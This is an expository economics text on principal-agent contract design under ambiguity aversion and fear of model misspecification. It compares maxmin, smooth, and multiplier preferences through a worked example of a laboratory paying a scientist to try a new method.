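Dumav and Khan emphasize that whether a contract can induce an action does not depend on the principal's beliefs. Their setting allows either side to be better informed, but the constraints describe the agent's choice, so only his beliefs enter them. The bonuses of 5 and 10, and the impossibility at ε = 0.3, would be the same even if the laboratory knew nothing. The ambiguity premium and the affordability thresholds do depend on the laboratory's own estimate of how often it will receive V and pay b, so they change if the laboratory is unsure too.

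The simplicity result relies more heavily on the asymmetry. Rigotti compares his model with Ghirardato's and a similar one by Sujoy Mukerji, in which both the principal and the agent follow Choquet expected utility. Those models give fairly standard incentive schemes, without the two-level structure. He attributes the difference to the lack of a simple way, in that framework, to make one party more confident than the other. In Rigotti's model, then, contracts are simple because the agent is less sure than his principal, not just because there is ambiguity. The failure of the sale also depends on this difference in confidence. If the scientist trusts the new method and the laboratory doubts it, the same reasoning suggests that he should buy the project and run it himself.

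Plain disagreement about the success rate can have the same effect as ambiguity when the contract pays a bonus for success. A scientist who was certain that the rate was 0.5 would also demand a bonus of 5 and refuse the same sale. Disagreement and ambiguity have different effects when the laboratory is free to bet against his beliefs. Suppose it can observe the method and needs no incentives. It could offer to pay him 6 if the new method fails and charge him 4 if it succeeds. The scientist who is certain of 0.5 expects to receive 1, enough for his effort, and accepts. The laboratory, believing 0.6, expects to pay nothing, and with higher stakes it would expect to make money from him. A maxmin scientist with a range of 0.5 to 0.7 would judge this offer at 0.7, where he loses 1 on average before counting his effort, and would turn it down. The best the laboratory can do with him is a flat wage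 of 1. Gottardi, Tallon and Ghirardato find the same contrast in a problem about how much discretion to leave an agent. With precise but different beliefs, the parties may gain from speculating against each other, but with multiple priors such a contract is never optimal. It is therefore safe to treat doubt as a lower estimate of θ only when the contract rewards success.

The laboratory also needs to know ε, and the models of Rigotti and of Dumav and Khan assume that it does. Rosenthal (2025), in *Simple Incentives and Diverse Beliefs*, finds that without this assumption, pay should often be a linear function of output instead of a single bonus. Misjudging ε can be expensive. Suppose that limited liability applies, everyone knows p, and the laboratory pays a bonus of 5, believing that ε is 0.1. If ε is really 0.15, the scientist needed 6.67, so he runs the old protocol. He still collects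 the 5 three times in ten, and the laboratory pays him 1.50 on average for work it could have had for nothing.

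## When ambiguity aversion lowers the cost instead of raising it

A scientist's doubts can also save the laboratory money. Suppose he accepts the figure of 0.6 for the new method but has lost confidence in the old protocol, perhaps because a supplier changed one of the ingredients. He now thinks the protocol succeeds at some rate between 0.2 and 0.4, while the laboratory still puts it at 0.3. Under the maxmin criterion he judges the protocol by 0.2, so the incentive constraint is

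0.6b − 1 ≥ 0.2b, or b ≥ 2.5.

He needed a bonus of 3.33 when he trusted both figures. Under limited liability, the smaller bonus lowers the laboratory's expected pay from 2 to 1.50 and its affordability threshold from 6.67 to 5. When penalties are possible, the smaller bonus saves nothing if he is risk-neutral, because the laboratory was already paying only for his effort. If he is risk-averse, it saves money because he bears less risk. With r = 0.2, as before, the bonus falls from 3.45 to 2.64 and expected pay from 1.29 to 1.17.

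### Weighing the models instead of taking the worst

Maxmin cannot say how much of this effect comes from what the scientist doesn't know and how much from his caution. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a criterion with a separate term for each. A person lists the models he considers relevant and gives each a likelihood. He works out the expected utility of a choice under each model, passes each result through an increasing function φ, and averages:

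value of a choice = E_μ[ φ( E_π[u] ) ],

where E_π is the average over outcomes under model π and E_μ is the average over models, using the likelihoods μ. If φ is a straight line, only the average model matters and he behaves as Savage's theory requires. If φ is concave, a model that promises less than the average hurts him more than an equally likely model that promises more helps him, so he dislikes disagreement among the models. In this scheme μ describes his information and φ describes his attitude to it.

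Epstein (2010), in *Three Paradoxes for the "Smooth Ambiguity" Model of Preference*, disputes that the model achieves this separation, using an Ellsberg-style thought experiment that challenges its axioms. In practice, separating the two terms would require seeing how the person bets on which model is true, and a bet on which account of the chemistry is right might take years to settle. A laboratory that knows only the smallest bonus its scientist accepts for one project can't tell wide doubts and mild aversion from narrow doubts and strong aversion. The separation is still useful for working out what would happen if either the doubts or the aversion changed.

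*The principal-agent problem with smooth ambiguity* (Kellner, 2017) applies this criterion to Grossman and Hart's contracting problem. The principal and agent have the same list of models and the same likelihoods, and differ only in that the agent is averse to ambiguity. We therefore no longer have to assume that the laboratory understands the new method better than the chemist it hired. Kellner uses φ(x) = −exp(−αx) for most of his results, where a higher α means more ambiguity aversion.

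Suppose the scientist is risk-neutral and thinks the new method succeeds at θ + ε or θ − ε, each with probability one half. The average of φ over the two models is

−½ exp(−α[f + (θ + ε)b − k]) − ½ exp(−α[f + (θ − ε)b − k]) = −exp(−α[f + θb − k]) × cosh(αεb).

A sure amount x has the value −exp(−αx). Setting the two equal gives the sure amount he considers as good as the contract:

x = f + θb − k − (1/α) log cosh(αεb).

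The last term is his ambiguity premium. It is zero when ε or b is zero, and it approaches εb, the maxmin premium, as α grows. With ε = 0.1 and no doubts about the old protocol, he needs a bonus of 3.54 at α = 1, 4.32 at α = 5 and 4.83 at α = 20, compared with 5 under maxmin. At α = 5 and a bonus of 4.32, the premium is 0.30, and he acts as if the new method succeeded 53 per cent of the time.

### Relative ambiguity decides the cost

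Each action has its own premium. Write F_new(b) and F_old(b) for the premiums on the new method and the old protocol. With an outside option of zero, the two constraints are

participation: f + θb − k ≥ F_new(b)

incentive: (θ − p)b ≥ k + F_new(b) − F_old(b).

Doubt about the new method always makes the participation constraint harder to satisfy. The premiums enter the incentive constraint only through their difference, because the scientist is comparing two ways of earning the same bonus. If the old protocol is the more ambiguous action, the difference is negative and a smaller bonus is enough. The table shows this for α = 5, with any doubtful rate equally likely to be 0.1 above or 0.1 below its average.

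| What the scientist is unsure about | Bonus | Expected pay, penalties allowed | Threshold, penalties allowed | Threshold, limited liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither action | 3.33 | 1.00 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| New method only | 4.32 | 1.30 | 4.32 | 8.64 |
| Old protocol only | 2.82 | 1.00 | 3.33 | 5.64 |
| Both equally | 3.33 | 1.20 | 4.01 | 6.67 |

Kellner proves the general rule for two actions. He calls one action more ambiguous than another if its possible success rates are more spread out around their average. If the action the principal wants is more ambiguous, replacing a neutral agent with an averse one cannot raise the principal's profit, because both constraints tighten and every contract that works for the averse agent also works for the neutral one. If the action is less ambiguous, profit may rise. If it is not ambiguous at all, any further increase in aversion leaves the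 principal at least as well off, however many outcomes there are.

In one of his examples, the action the principal wants succeeds exactly 80 per cent of the time. The easier action either always succeeds or always fails, and the agent gives these two models weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The agent is also risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of pay. When α rises from 0.5 to 2, the expected wage falls from 0.391 to 0.380. It would be 0.36 if the principal could see the action, so the increase in ambiguity aversion removes more than a third of the cost of hidden action. By contrast, introducing risk aversion in the standard model never helps the principal.

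Under this rule, ambiguity aversion normally makes innovation more expensive. A laboratory knows its old protocol far better than the new method, so the action it wants to pay for has the larger premium. Kellner's example is a scientist who can develop an entirely new approach or adopt an existing technology with less effort. He thinks ambiguity aversion may often lower the cost in other settings, because people usually understand the action they take every day better than alternatives that nobody tries. A technician whose careful procedure has a long record, and who is tempted by an untested shortcut, will stick to the procedure for less money if he dislikes unknown odds.

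### More doubt and more aversion

Kellner shows that an increase in ambiguity and an increase in aversion to it can move profit in opposite directions. He considers a uniform increase in ambiguity, which adds the same spread to the possible success rates of both actions.

Suppose the scientist knows one action's success rate exactly. For the other, he puts a weight of one half on the central rate and one quarter on each of the rates 0.1 above and below it. More aversion means raising α from 5 to 20. More ambiguity means moving a weight of one half, for both actions, from the central rate to the rates 0.1 above and below it. The table gives the bonus he needs.

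| | Doubt mainly about the new method | Doubt mainly about the old protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point (α = 5) | 3.88 | 2.99 |
| More aversion (α = 20) | 4.65 | 2.67 |
| More ambiguity about both (α = 5) | 3.61 | 3.10 |

More aversion magnifies any existing difference in ambiguity between the two actions, while a uniform increase in ambiguity shrinks that difference by making the actions more alike. When the doubt is mainly about the old protocol, the laboratory loses an advantage and also has to compensate the scientist for new doubts about the method it wants, so Kellner proves that its profit never rises. When the doubt is mainly about the new method, the bonus falls but the premium in the participation constraint grows, and the result depends on which change is larger. In the example, expected pay falls from 2.33 to 2.17 under limited liability but rises from 1.16 to 1.23 if penalties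 are possible.

Costs need not rise steadily with aversion. Suppose the scientist thinks the new method's rate is equally likely to be 0.1 above or below average, but gives each of those deviations only a one in two thousand chance for the old protocol. The bonus is 3.33 with no aversion, rises to 4.44 at α = 20, and falls to 3.56 at α = 100. This happens because a moderately averse scientist ignores the remote possibility that the old protocol is worse than its record, while an extremely averse one gives it almost as much attention as his doubts about the new method. Kellner gives an example with the same pattern and concludes that his rule compares an averse agent with a neutral one, not any two degrees of aversion. The reversal requires very strong aversion, so a laboratory should not count on it.

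### Contracts that take the ambiguity out of the wanted action

A principal who can't change what the agent knows can sometimes base the agent's pay on something less ambiguous. In *Tournaments as a Response to Ambiguity Aversion in Incentive Contracts*, Kellner studies when a principal should pay two identical agents by rank. The agents don't know the success rate of the action the principal wants, but they know it is the same for both.

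Suppose two scientists can both use the new method, which succeeds at an unknown rate q. If one succeeds and the other fails, the winner gets a high payment and the loser a low one. If they tie, each gets the midpoint. When both innovate, each wins with probability q(1 − q) and loses with the same probability, so each expects the midpoint whatever q is, and the ambiguity premium on innovating disappears. A scientist who secretly runs the old protocol, which succeeds at rate p, lowers his expected payment by (q − p)/2 times the gap between the high and low payments. If he follows maxmin, he fears that the new method will work well for his rival, so he evaluates running the old protocol at the highest possible q. With p = 0.3 and q between 0.5 and 0.7, the smallest gap that keeps him innovating is 2/(0.7 − 0.3) = 5.

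If penalties are allowed, the laboratory can pay a winner 3.50, pay each scientist 1 for a tie and charge a loser 1.50. Its expected cost per scientist is then 1, which equals the cost of the effort, compared with 1.50 for an individual bonus. Kellner proves that a tournament always achieves this minimum when the agents are averse to ambiguity but not to risk. Under limited liability, the payments become 5, 2.50 and 0, and expected pay is 2.50, compared with 3 for an individual bonus. If the scientists trusted the 0.6, the individual bonus would be cheaper, costing 2 compared with 3.33 for the tournament.

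The scheme depends on each scientist expecting the other to innovate. If he expects his rival to run the old protocol, innovating gains him at worst (0.5 − 0.3)/2 × 5 = 0.50, which does not cover his effort. Both may therefore settle on the old protocol. A tournament also makes each agent's pay depend on his rival's luck, which makes it less attractive when agents are risk-averse. Kellner finds that tournaments need not be optimal for such agents, although ambiguity aversion still favours them in many cases.

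With a single agent and more than two outcomes, the same motive can produce odd pay scales. In an example from Kellner's 2017 paper, a firm hires someone to market a product to two consumers. Without marketing, each buys with probability 0.3. Marketing raises this to 0.5 for the first consumer, whose habits the firm knows from social media data. For the second, the new probability may be 0.5 or somewhat higher or lower.

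| Units sold | Probability without effort | Average probability with effort | Does the agent know the probability with effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | No |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.25 | No |

If the agent works, the chance of selling exactly one unit is 0.5 whatever the second consumer does, because the first is equally likely to buy or not. Two sales are nearly three times as likely with effort as without, so under the standard theory the firm would pay most for two. But an agent who dislikes ambiguity discounts that payment. If his effort costs 1 and he is risk-neutral, a bonus of 12.50 for selling exactly one unit motivates him with no ambiguity premium. A risk-averse agent finds such a large bonus unattractive, so the firm would compromise by paying more for two sales than for none. If his risk aversion is small enough relative to his ambiguity aversion,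 one sale still earns him the most.

A salesman paid this way would want to hide his second sale. Kellner acknowledges this problem and suggests that the firm would then pay the same for one sale as for two. This contract is coarse, like the two-level ones Rigotti derived, but for a different reason. Pay also no longer follows statistical inference, since the firm ignores a difference that is good evidence of effort.

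Kellner shows that when there are only two outcomes, the agent earns more for success than for failure if the wanted action is at least as ambiguous as the alternative, or if every success rate the agent considers for the alternative is below the wanted action's average. The running example meets the second condition if the old protocol's possible success rates are all below 0.6.

### Raises that motivate, and agents who work too hard

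Under Kellner's exponential φ, as under maxmin, the fixed payment does not motivate the agent, so the principal can cut it until the agent is indifferent between the contract and his outside option. This argument fails if people become less averse to ambiguity as they become better off.

Kellner constructs a case in which the costly action either always succeeds or always fails, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, while the less costly action succeeds half the time. No contract that holds the agent to his outside option can induce the costly action. If the principal makes him slightly better off, his ambiguity aversion falls and some contracts can induce it. The agent then earns more than his outside option, even without limited liability protection.

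The running example behaves similarly if φ is a logarithm, under which aversion falls as the agent's position improves. Suppose the new method's probability of success is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9. The scientist needs a bonus of 5.69 without a salary, but only 3.86 with a salary of 3. The laboratory would not want to add the salary, because it raises expected pay from 3.41 to 5.32. Using a salary to motivate the scientist makes sense only when bonuses alone fail or when success is valuable enough to justify the expense.

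When the agent has more than two actions, he may be tempted to work harder than the principal wants. In another of Kellner's examples, the wanted action succeeds 70 per cent of the time on average, give or take 15 points. A slightly costlier action succeeds 67.5 per cent of the time, and the agent is 98 per cent sure of that figure. A bonus of about 2.0 is enough to make the wanted action better than the easiest one, but the agent then prefers the costlier action because he is more certain of its odds. The principal has to raise the bonus to about 3.6 before his remaining 2 per cent of doubt puts him off the costlier action. In the standard model, the principal always has to worry about at least one action that is easier than the one she wants.

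### Small bonuses and large ones

Maxmin and the smooth criterion differ most when the bonus is small. The maxmin premium is εb, and the smooth premium is roughly αε²b²/2 when b is small. Cutting a small bonus to a tenth therefore cuts the maxmin premium to a tenth and the smooth premium to about a hundredth. Lang (2012), in *Contracting in the Presence of Uncertainty*, calls the maxmin pattern first-order ambiguity aversion and the smooth pattern second-order. The distinction affects whether it is worth giving an agent any incentive at all.

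Lang considers an agent who can choose any level of effort and for whom the first bit of effort is almost no burden. If his aversion is second-order, the principal always ties some of his pay to performance, because a small bonus raises output in proportion to its size while the premium is negligible. If his aversion is first-order, a flat wage and zero effort can be optimal, because even the smallest bonus carries a premium in proportion to its size. In a later article, *First-Order and Second-Order Ambiguity Aversion*, Lang extends the point to investment and insurance.

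His worked example shows when the premium exceeds the gain from effort. A success is worth 1, effort e costs e²/2, and the principal puts the chance of success at μ(e) = 1 − m·exp(−e), so m is the chance of failure with no effort. The agent follows maxmin, and his lowest estimate of the chance of success is half of μ(e). To induce effort e, the principal needs a bonus of 2e/μ′(e), where μ′(e) is the rate at which effort raises the chance of success. She expects to pay an ambiguity premium of eμ(e)/μ′(e). For a small increase in effort from zero, the gain per unit of effort is m and the premium per unit is (1 − m)/m. The gain is smaller whenever m is below about 0.62. At m = 0.5, the gain is 0.5 and the premium is 1, so the principal pays a flat wage.

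In a second model, Lang gives the agent a smooth criterion and a linear contract, under which he keeps a share of output. Both the noise in output and its unknown average are normally distributed. If effort costs e²/2, the best share is

1 / (1 + A[σ₁² + (1 + B)σ₂²]),

where A is risk aversion, B is ambiguity aversion, σ₁² is the variance of the noise and σ₂² is the variance of the unknown average. With A = 1 and both variances equal to 0.5, raising B from 0 to 2 lowers the share from one half to one third. No finite B lowers it to zero.

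This result offers less hope for the laboratory than it seems to, because innovating in the running example is all or nothing. A small bonus doesn't buy a small amount of innovation, so its low premium is of no use. The laboratory needs a bonus large enough to cover the whole effort cost, and at large bonuses the smooth criterion increasingly resembles maxmin. If the scientist has no doubts about the old protocol, the gain he perceives from innovating, before effort, is

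(θ − p)b − (1/α) log cosh(αεb).

Another unit of bonus changes this gain by θ − p − ε·tanh(αεb), where tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as the bonus grows. If ε is smaller than θ − p, the gain keeps growing, and a large enough bonus will always get the scientist to innovate. If ε is larger, the new method might be worse than the old protocol. Beyond a certain point, a larger bonus then makes innovation less attractive, because with more money at stake the scientist puts more weight on the model in which the new method is worse.

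For ε = 0.4, the new method's success rate is 0.2 under one of his models and 1 under the other. The perceived gain peaks at 0.316/α, when the bonus is 2.43/α. This peak is the incentive capacity, the largest difference in value he can perceive between the two actions under any contract. At α = 0.2 the capacity is 1.58, which exceeds the effort cost of 1, and a bonus of 4.30 is enough. A bonus of 30 would fail because he would perceive a gain of only 0.42. If α is above 0.316, no bonus will get him to innovate.

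## When the agent distrusts every model: the limit on what any bonus can achieve

So far, bonuses have failed outright only when the scientist took seriously some model in which the new method was no better than the old protocol. If he fears misspecification, every bonus may fail even though the new method is better in every model he has heard of. Suppose he accepts 0.6 as the best available figure for the new method and 0.3 for the old protocol, but suspects that both figures rest on a mistaken account of the chemistry. He can't say what the right account would be.

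### The penalty for departing from a model

If this scientist gave equal attention to every way of being wrong, he would have to plan for a success rate of zero. The multiplier criterion lets him take wrong models seriously by degrees. Hansen and Sargent brought it into decision theory from robust control, a branch of engineering that designs systems to keep working when the model behind them is inaccurate. He starts from a reference model q, considers every other model r, and adds a penalty that grows with the distance between the two:

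value of a choice = minimum, over all models r, of { E_r[u] + (1/λ) D(r‖q) }.

Here u is the utility of pay, λ is the distrust parameter, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or relative entropy. D is the average, under r's probabilities, of the logarithm of the ratio of r's probability to q's for each outcome. It is zero when the two models agree. If the success rate is 0.6 under q, the divergence is 0.02 when the rate under r is 0.5, 0.18 when it is 0.3, and 0.92 when it is zero.

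Dividing these divergences by λ gives the penalties, so a higher λ means smaller penalties for distortions. As λ approaches zero, the scientist trusts his reference model completely. As λ grows without limit, the penalties vanish and he values a contract at its lowest payment, as a maxmin agent would if his list included every conceivable model.

Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, describes the minimum as the choice of an imaginary opponent who wants to hurt the decision maker but is penalized for each distortion of the model. The decision maker uses this exercise to find out how badly a plan would do if his model were somewhat wrong, and he doesn't have to believe the opponent exists.

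In the running example, a model is simply a success rate. If the scientist is risk-neutral, he values the chance of a bonus b under the new method by choosing the rate r that minimises

rb + (1/λ)[ r log(r/θ) + (1 − r) log((1 − r)/(1 − θ)) ].

Setting the derivative with respect to r equal to zero gives

r/(1 − r) = e^(−λb) × θ/(1 − θ).

He therefore multiplies the odds of success by e^(−λb), which is smaller when the bonus is larger. Substituting this rate back in, and including the fixed payment and the effort cost, gives his value for innovating:

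f − (1/λ) log(1 − θ + θe^(−λb)) − k.

The same closed form applies to any number of outcomes. The multiplier value of a pay schedule is −(1/λ) log E_q[exp(−λu)]. Under the worst-case model, each outcome's probability is its probability under q times exp(−λu), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

### Why a larger bonus buys less

The next table shows how the worst-case rates change with the bonus when λ = 0.3. As in Mudekereza's model, the scientist applies the same λ to both methods. The perceived gain is how much more he values the contract if he innovates, before subtracting his effort.

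| Bonus | Worst-case rate, new method | Worst-case rate, old protocol | Perceived gain | Gain if he trusted the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 3.86 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 1.70 | 3.00 |
| 20 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 1.86 | 6.00 |

At a bonus of 10, the agent's worst-case expected payment is 0.07 × 10 = 0.70. The criterion adds a penalty of 2.12 because 0.07 is so far from 0.6, which brings the value he puts on the bonus to 2.81. Another unit of bonus raises the perceived gain by the difference between the two worst-case rates, which is 0.29 at a bonus of 1 and 0.05 at a bonus of 10. Mudekereza calls incentives of this kind self-defeating, since raising the reward also shifts the agent's attention towards the outcome in which he doesn't receive it.

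Under maxmin, the scientist also used a pessimistic rate, but it stayed at the bottom of his range for every positive bonus, so each extra unit of pay added as much as the last.

### The ceiling on incentives

However large the bonus, the scientist can always consider the possibility that the new method is certain to fail. The divergence of certain failure from a success rate of θ is log(1/(1 − θ)), so the penalty is (1/λ) log(1/(1 − θ)) whatever the bonus. He therefore never values his chance of the bonus above this amount. At λ = 0.3, the limit is 3.05 for the new method and 1.19 for the old protocol. As the bonus grows, both values approach their limits, and the difference between them approaches

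(1/λ) log((1 − p)/(1 − θ)).

This limit is his incentive capacity. At λ = 0.3 it is 1.87, enough to cover an effort cost of 1. In general, a large enough bonus will get him to innovate if and only if

λk < log((1 − p)/(1 − θ)).

The right-hand side is about 0.56 in the running example, so no bonus works once λ reaches that value. The next table shows the cost of innovation as λ approaches it.

| λ | Bonus | Expected pay, penalties allowed | Threshold, penalties allowed | Threshold, limited liability |
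|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.33 | 1.00 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| 0.3 | 3.86 | 1.55 | 5.16 | 7.72 |
| 0.5 | 5.67 | 2.74 | 9.12 | 11.34 |
| 0.55 | 8.55 | 4.49 | 14.97 | 17.11 |
| 0.56 and above | none works | – | none | none |

Most of the increase in the bonus comes near the end of the range. The first half of the range adds about half a unit, while going from 0.5 to 0.55 adds almost three. A laboratory may therefore see little warning in its wage bill that a scientist is close to the point where no bonus is large enough to motivate them.

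The capacity depends only on the failure rates because a large bonus pushes the worst case towards certain failure. Distrust is therefore especially damaging when even the new method is unlikely to succeed. Suppose an established method works 1 per cent of the time and a new one 10 per cent. A scientist who trusts these figures needs a bonus of 1/0.09 = 11.1, which may be small compared with the value of a success. But the failure rate falls only from 0.99 to 0.90, so the capacity is 0.095/λ and no bonus works once λ exceeds 0.095.

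Now suppose the established method works 90 per cent of the time and the new one 99 per cent. The trusting scientist still needs 11.1. But because the failure rate falls tenfold, the capacity is 2.30/λ, about 24 times as large. Under this criterion, bonuses are much better at paying for reliability than for rare discoveries.

### Doubting the weights and doubting the models

Suppose the scientist has two models, which give the new method success rates of 0.5 and 0.7, and the laboratory gives each model a weight of one half. He might doubt the weights or the models. Hansen and Miao (2018), in *Aversion to Ambiguity and Model Misspecification in Dynamic Stochastic Environments*, set up a separate problem for each kind of doubt, each with a relative-entropy penalty.

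If he trusts the models but not the weights, the worst distortion he can consider puts all the weight on 0.5. Innovating still raises his expected bonus by at least (0.5 − 0.3)b, so a bonus of 5 is enough however much he dislikes ambiguity. Mudekereza shows that penalising distorted weights by relative entropy gives the smooth criterion with an exponential φ, which Kellner used. A large enough bonus will always persuade such an agent to innovate, as long as innovating raises his chance of earning it under every model on his list.

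If he distrusts the models, the list gives him no such assurance. There are two main ways to combine distrust with a list. Under average robust control, a person works out the multiplier value under each listed model and then averages the results using the weights μ:

value of a choice = E_μ[ −(1/λ) log E_q[exp(−λu)] ].

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues proposed this criterion, and Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, derived it from axioms. Mudekereza adopts it because it fits a scientist who accepts the laboratory's weights on the models but doubts the models themselves. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues' main criterion instead takes the lowest multiplier value on the list, so a person who follows it is cautious both about which model is best and about whether any of them is right. In the next table, the old protocol has a single reference rate of 0.3.

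| How the scientist treats the list (0.5 and 0.7) | Bonus at λ = 0.3 | No bonus works once λ reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the models and the weights | 3.33 | never |
| Trusts the models, judges by the worst one | 5.00 | never |
| Distrusts the average model, 0.6 | 3.86 | 0.56 |
| Distrusts each model, averages the values | 3.76 | 0.59 |
| Distrusts each model, takes the lowest value | 9.02 | 0.34 |

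The first two rows do not use λ. With average robust control, innovation is slightly cheaper under the list of two models than under the single figure of 0.6, and a laboratory may be able to exploit this when it chooses which models to present. The last row shows that the two kinds of caution reinforce each other. Judging by the worst model adds 1.67 to the bonus when the scientist trusts the list, but more than five when the scientist distrusts it.

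The axioms behind these criteria explain why the size of the bonus matters so much. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's certainty independence, mixing two contracts with the same sure payment scales both down but never changes their ranking. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that this axiom makes a person who posits a set of models neutral towards misspecification. To allow for fear of misspecification, they require only that the ranking stay the same when one sure payment replaces another at the same weight in the mixture. A fixed salary therefore still has no effect on the scientist's choice, but doubling all the stakes may change it.

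Lanzani's axioms add a distinction between the question of which listed model is best and the question of what outcome will follow. The sure-thing principle, Savage's rule that a person choosing between two bets ignores events on which they pay the same, holds for bets on the first question and, when the model is given, for bets on the second. It may fail for bets that depend on both. Another axiom requires the person to be equally worried about misspecification whichever listed model turns out to fit best, so a single λ applies to the whole list. A third makes him neutral to uncertainty about which model is best. Without it, the criterion would apply a curved function to each model's value before averaging.

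The definition of incentive capacity allows every contract, including ones no laboratory would offer. Suppose the scientist uses average robust control with λ = 1 and gives equal weight to two models, one in which the new method succeeds 1 per cent of the time and one in which it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. No bonus for success will get him to innovate, because the gain he perceives never exceeds 0.80. But a payment of about 5.6 for failure would. Under the first model he is almost sure to collect it, and this raises the average by more than the second model lowers it. Mudekereza uses such payments for failure to derive a lower bound on capacity, which grows without limit as the success rate in the pessimistic model approaches zero. The scientist could easily collect such a payment by ruining the experiment, so a high capacity doesn't always mean that the laboratory has a usable way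 to motivate him.

### What remains of the standard contract

Mudekereza applies average robust control to Grossman and Hart's problem and finds that much of the standard analysis still holds. If any contract can get the agent to take a given action, there is a cheapest one. Under that contract, the agent is indifferent between accepting and taking his outside option. Unless the action is the least costly one available, he is also indifferent between that action and at least one other.

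The first indifference holds because the principal can lower the utility of every payment equally without changing the agent's choice of action, as with Kellner's exponential φ. She cannot do this under limited liability. At λ = 0.5, a scientist who receives 5.67 for success and nothing for failure values the job at 0.66 more than his outside option.

Distrust also limits punishment. The agent can consider a model in which a given outcome is certain, at a penalty of (1/λ) log(1/q), where q is the outcome's reference probability. If the payment for any outcome is so low that this calculation values the whole contract below his outside option, he will refuse the contract. Mudekereza uses this limit to prove that a cheapest contract exists, but it also weakens Mirrlees's threat of a drastic fine for a rare outcome. Suppose that outcome has a one in a million chance. A risk-neutral scientist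 who trusts the model would accept a fine of 100,000 in return for an extra 0.10 of expected pay. A scientist who distrusts it, with λ = 0.3, an effort cost of 1 and an outside option of zero, would refuse any contract with a fine above about 45, however much it paid for other outcomes.

Mudekereza also argues that distrust makes contracts more complicated, and gives an example with three outcomes worth 0, 1 and 2. The easy action produces these with probabilities 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. The innovative action takes one unit of effort and has two equally weighted models, one with probabilities 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30, and the other with 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45. No linear contract, in which the agent's utility from pay changes by a constant amount with each step in the outcome, can get him to innovate. Innovation makes the highest and lowest outcomes more likely, and under a linear contract a distrustful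 agent dislikes that spread whether his pay rises or falls with the outcome.

The example is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three distributions have the same average outcome of 1. Even an agent with no distrust would see no gain from innovating under a linear contract, and so would not make the effort. Linear pay fails here mainly because of the probabilities chosen, although distrust makes the failure worse.

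A contract that pays for either extreme outcome and nothing for the middle one does work. The payment, in units of utility, is 1/0.65 = 1.54 for the trusting agent and 1.92 at λ = 1. Distrust raises the payment here without changing the shape of the contract. In Mudekereza's wider argument, distrust does affect the shape, because the agent's worst-case probabilities change with every payment and the principal has to account for this when she sets the payments.

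### When distrust lowers the bonus

One would expect a more distrustful agent to cost more, and Mudekereza gives a condition under which he never costs less. Under any contract, the worst-case model for each action diverges from the reference model by some amount. With several listed models, Mudekereza averages the divergences. The condition is that this divergence, or average, is at least as large for the wanted action as for every alternative, under every contract and at every level of distrust λ. Equivalently, raising λ never increases the value of the wanted action relative to the others. A higher λ therefore cannot make any new contract work, so the principal's wage bill cannot fall.

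The condition is so restrictive that the proposition never applies to the simplest version of the problem, which has two outcomes and one model per action, as in the running example. Under a very large bonus for success, the worst case for each action approaches certain failure. The divergences approach log(1/(1 − θ)) for the new method and log(1/(1 − p)) for the old, so the condition requires θ to be at least p. Under a very large payment for failure, the worst case approaches certain success, the divergences approach log(1/θ) and log(1/p), and the condition requires θ to be at most p. Both requirements can hold only if the two success rates are equal, and in that case no contract can pay for the effort anyway.

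In the running example, the wage bill nevertheless rises with λ at every step. For a case where distrust helps, suppose the old protocol succeeds half the time and the new method nine times in ten.

| λ | Bonus | Expected pay, limited liability | Expected pay, penalties allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 2.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.15 | 1.94 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 2.14 | 1.93 | 1.35 |
| 1.5 | 2.81 | 2.53 | 2.08 |

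As λ grows, the required bonus first falls and then rises, and no bonus works once λ reaches about 1.61. When λ is small, distrust lowers the value of each action by roughly λ/2 times the variance of pay. That variance is 0.25b² for the old protocol, a coin toss, and only 0.09b² for the new method, so a little distrust hurts the old protocol more. A positive bonus falls at first only if p and θ add up to more than one, as they do here. In the running example, the variances are 0.21b² and 0.24b², so even a little distrust works against the new method.

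This resembles Kellner's finding that ambiguity aversion can make the wanted action cheaper if the alternative is more ambiguous. But here it can happen even if the scientist knows the old protocol as well as the new one. He applies the same λ to both methods, and this lowers the value he places on the old one more because its outcome is harder to predict even if its model is right.

The laboratory saves money from the smaller bonus only under limited liability. If penalties are allowed, expected pay rises throughout the table, even where the bonus falls. The trusting scientist needed only his effort cost of 1, but a distrustful one also wants compensation for uncertain pay. For a risk-neutral scientist, this extra compensation outweighs the benefit of a smaller bonus.

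### The objection that this is only risk aversion

With one model per action, the distrustful agent behaves exactly like someone who trusts the model and is more risk-averse. Since −(1/λ) log is a decreasing function, maximising −(1/λ) log E_q[exp(−λu)] is the same as minimising E_q[exp(−λu)], or maximising the expected value of −exp(−λu). This is ordinary expected utility with a more curved utility function. If u is simply money, it is the textbook case of constant absolute risk aversion, with λ as the coefficient of risk aversion. A risk-neutral scientist with λ = 0.2 needs a bonus of 3.58. So does a trusting scientist with a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.2 whose effort has a fixed cost in money. (The variance formula, which gave 3.45 for such a scientist, is an approximation.)

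The ceiling on incentives is also not entirely new. The utility function −exp(−λu) can never rise above zero, which limits how much any prize can be worth to the agent. Economists who assume such a utility function for money get the same ceiling without mentioning misspecification. Mudekereza assumes that u itself has no upper limit, so a trusting agent has no ceiling and any ceiling must come from λ. But a laboratory that sees only which bonuses its scientist accepts can't tell whether the ceiling comes from his doubts or from his taste for money. Strzalecki acknowledges the general point, which several earlier authors had noticed, that choices among bets that all depend on the same distrusted probabilities can't separate the multiplier criterion from expected utility.

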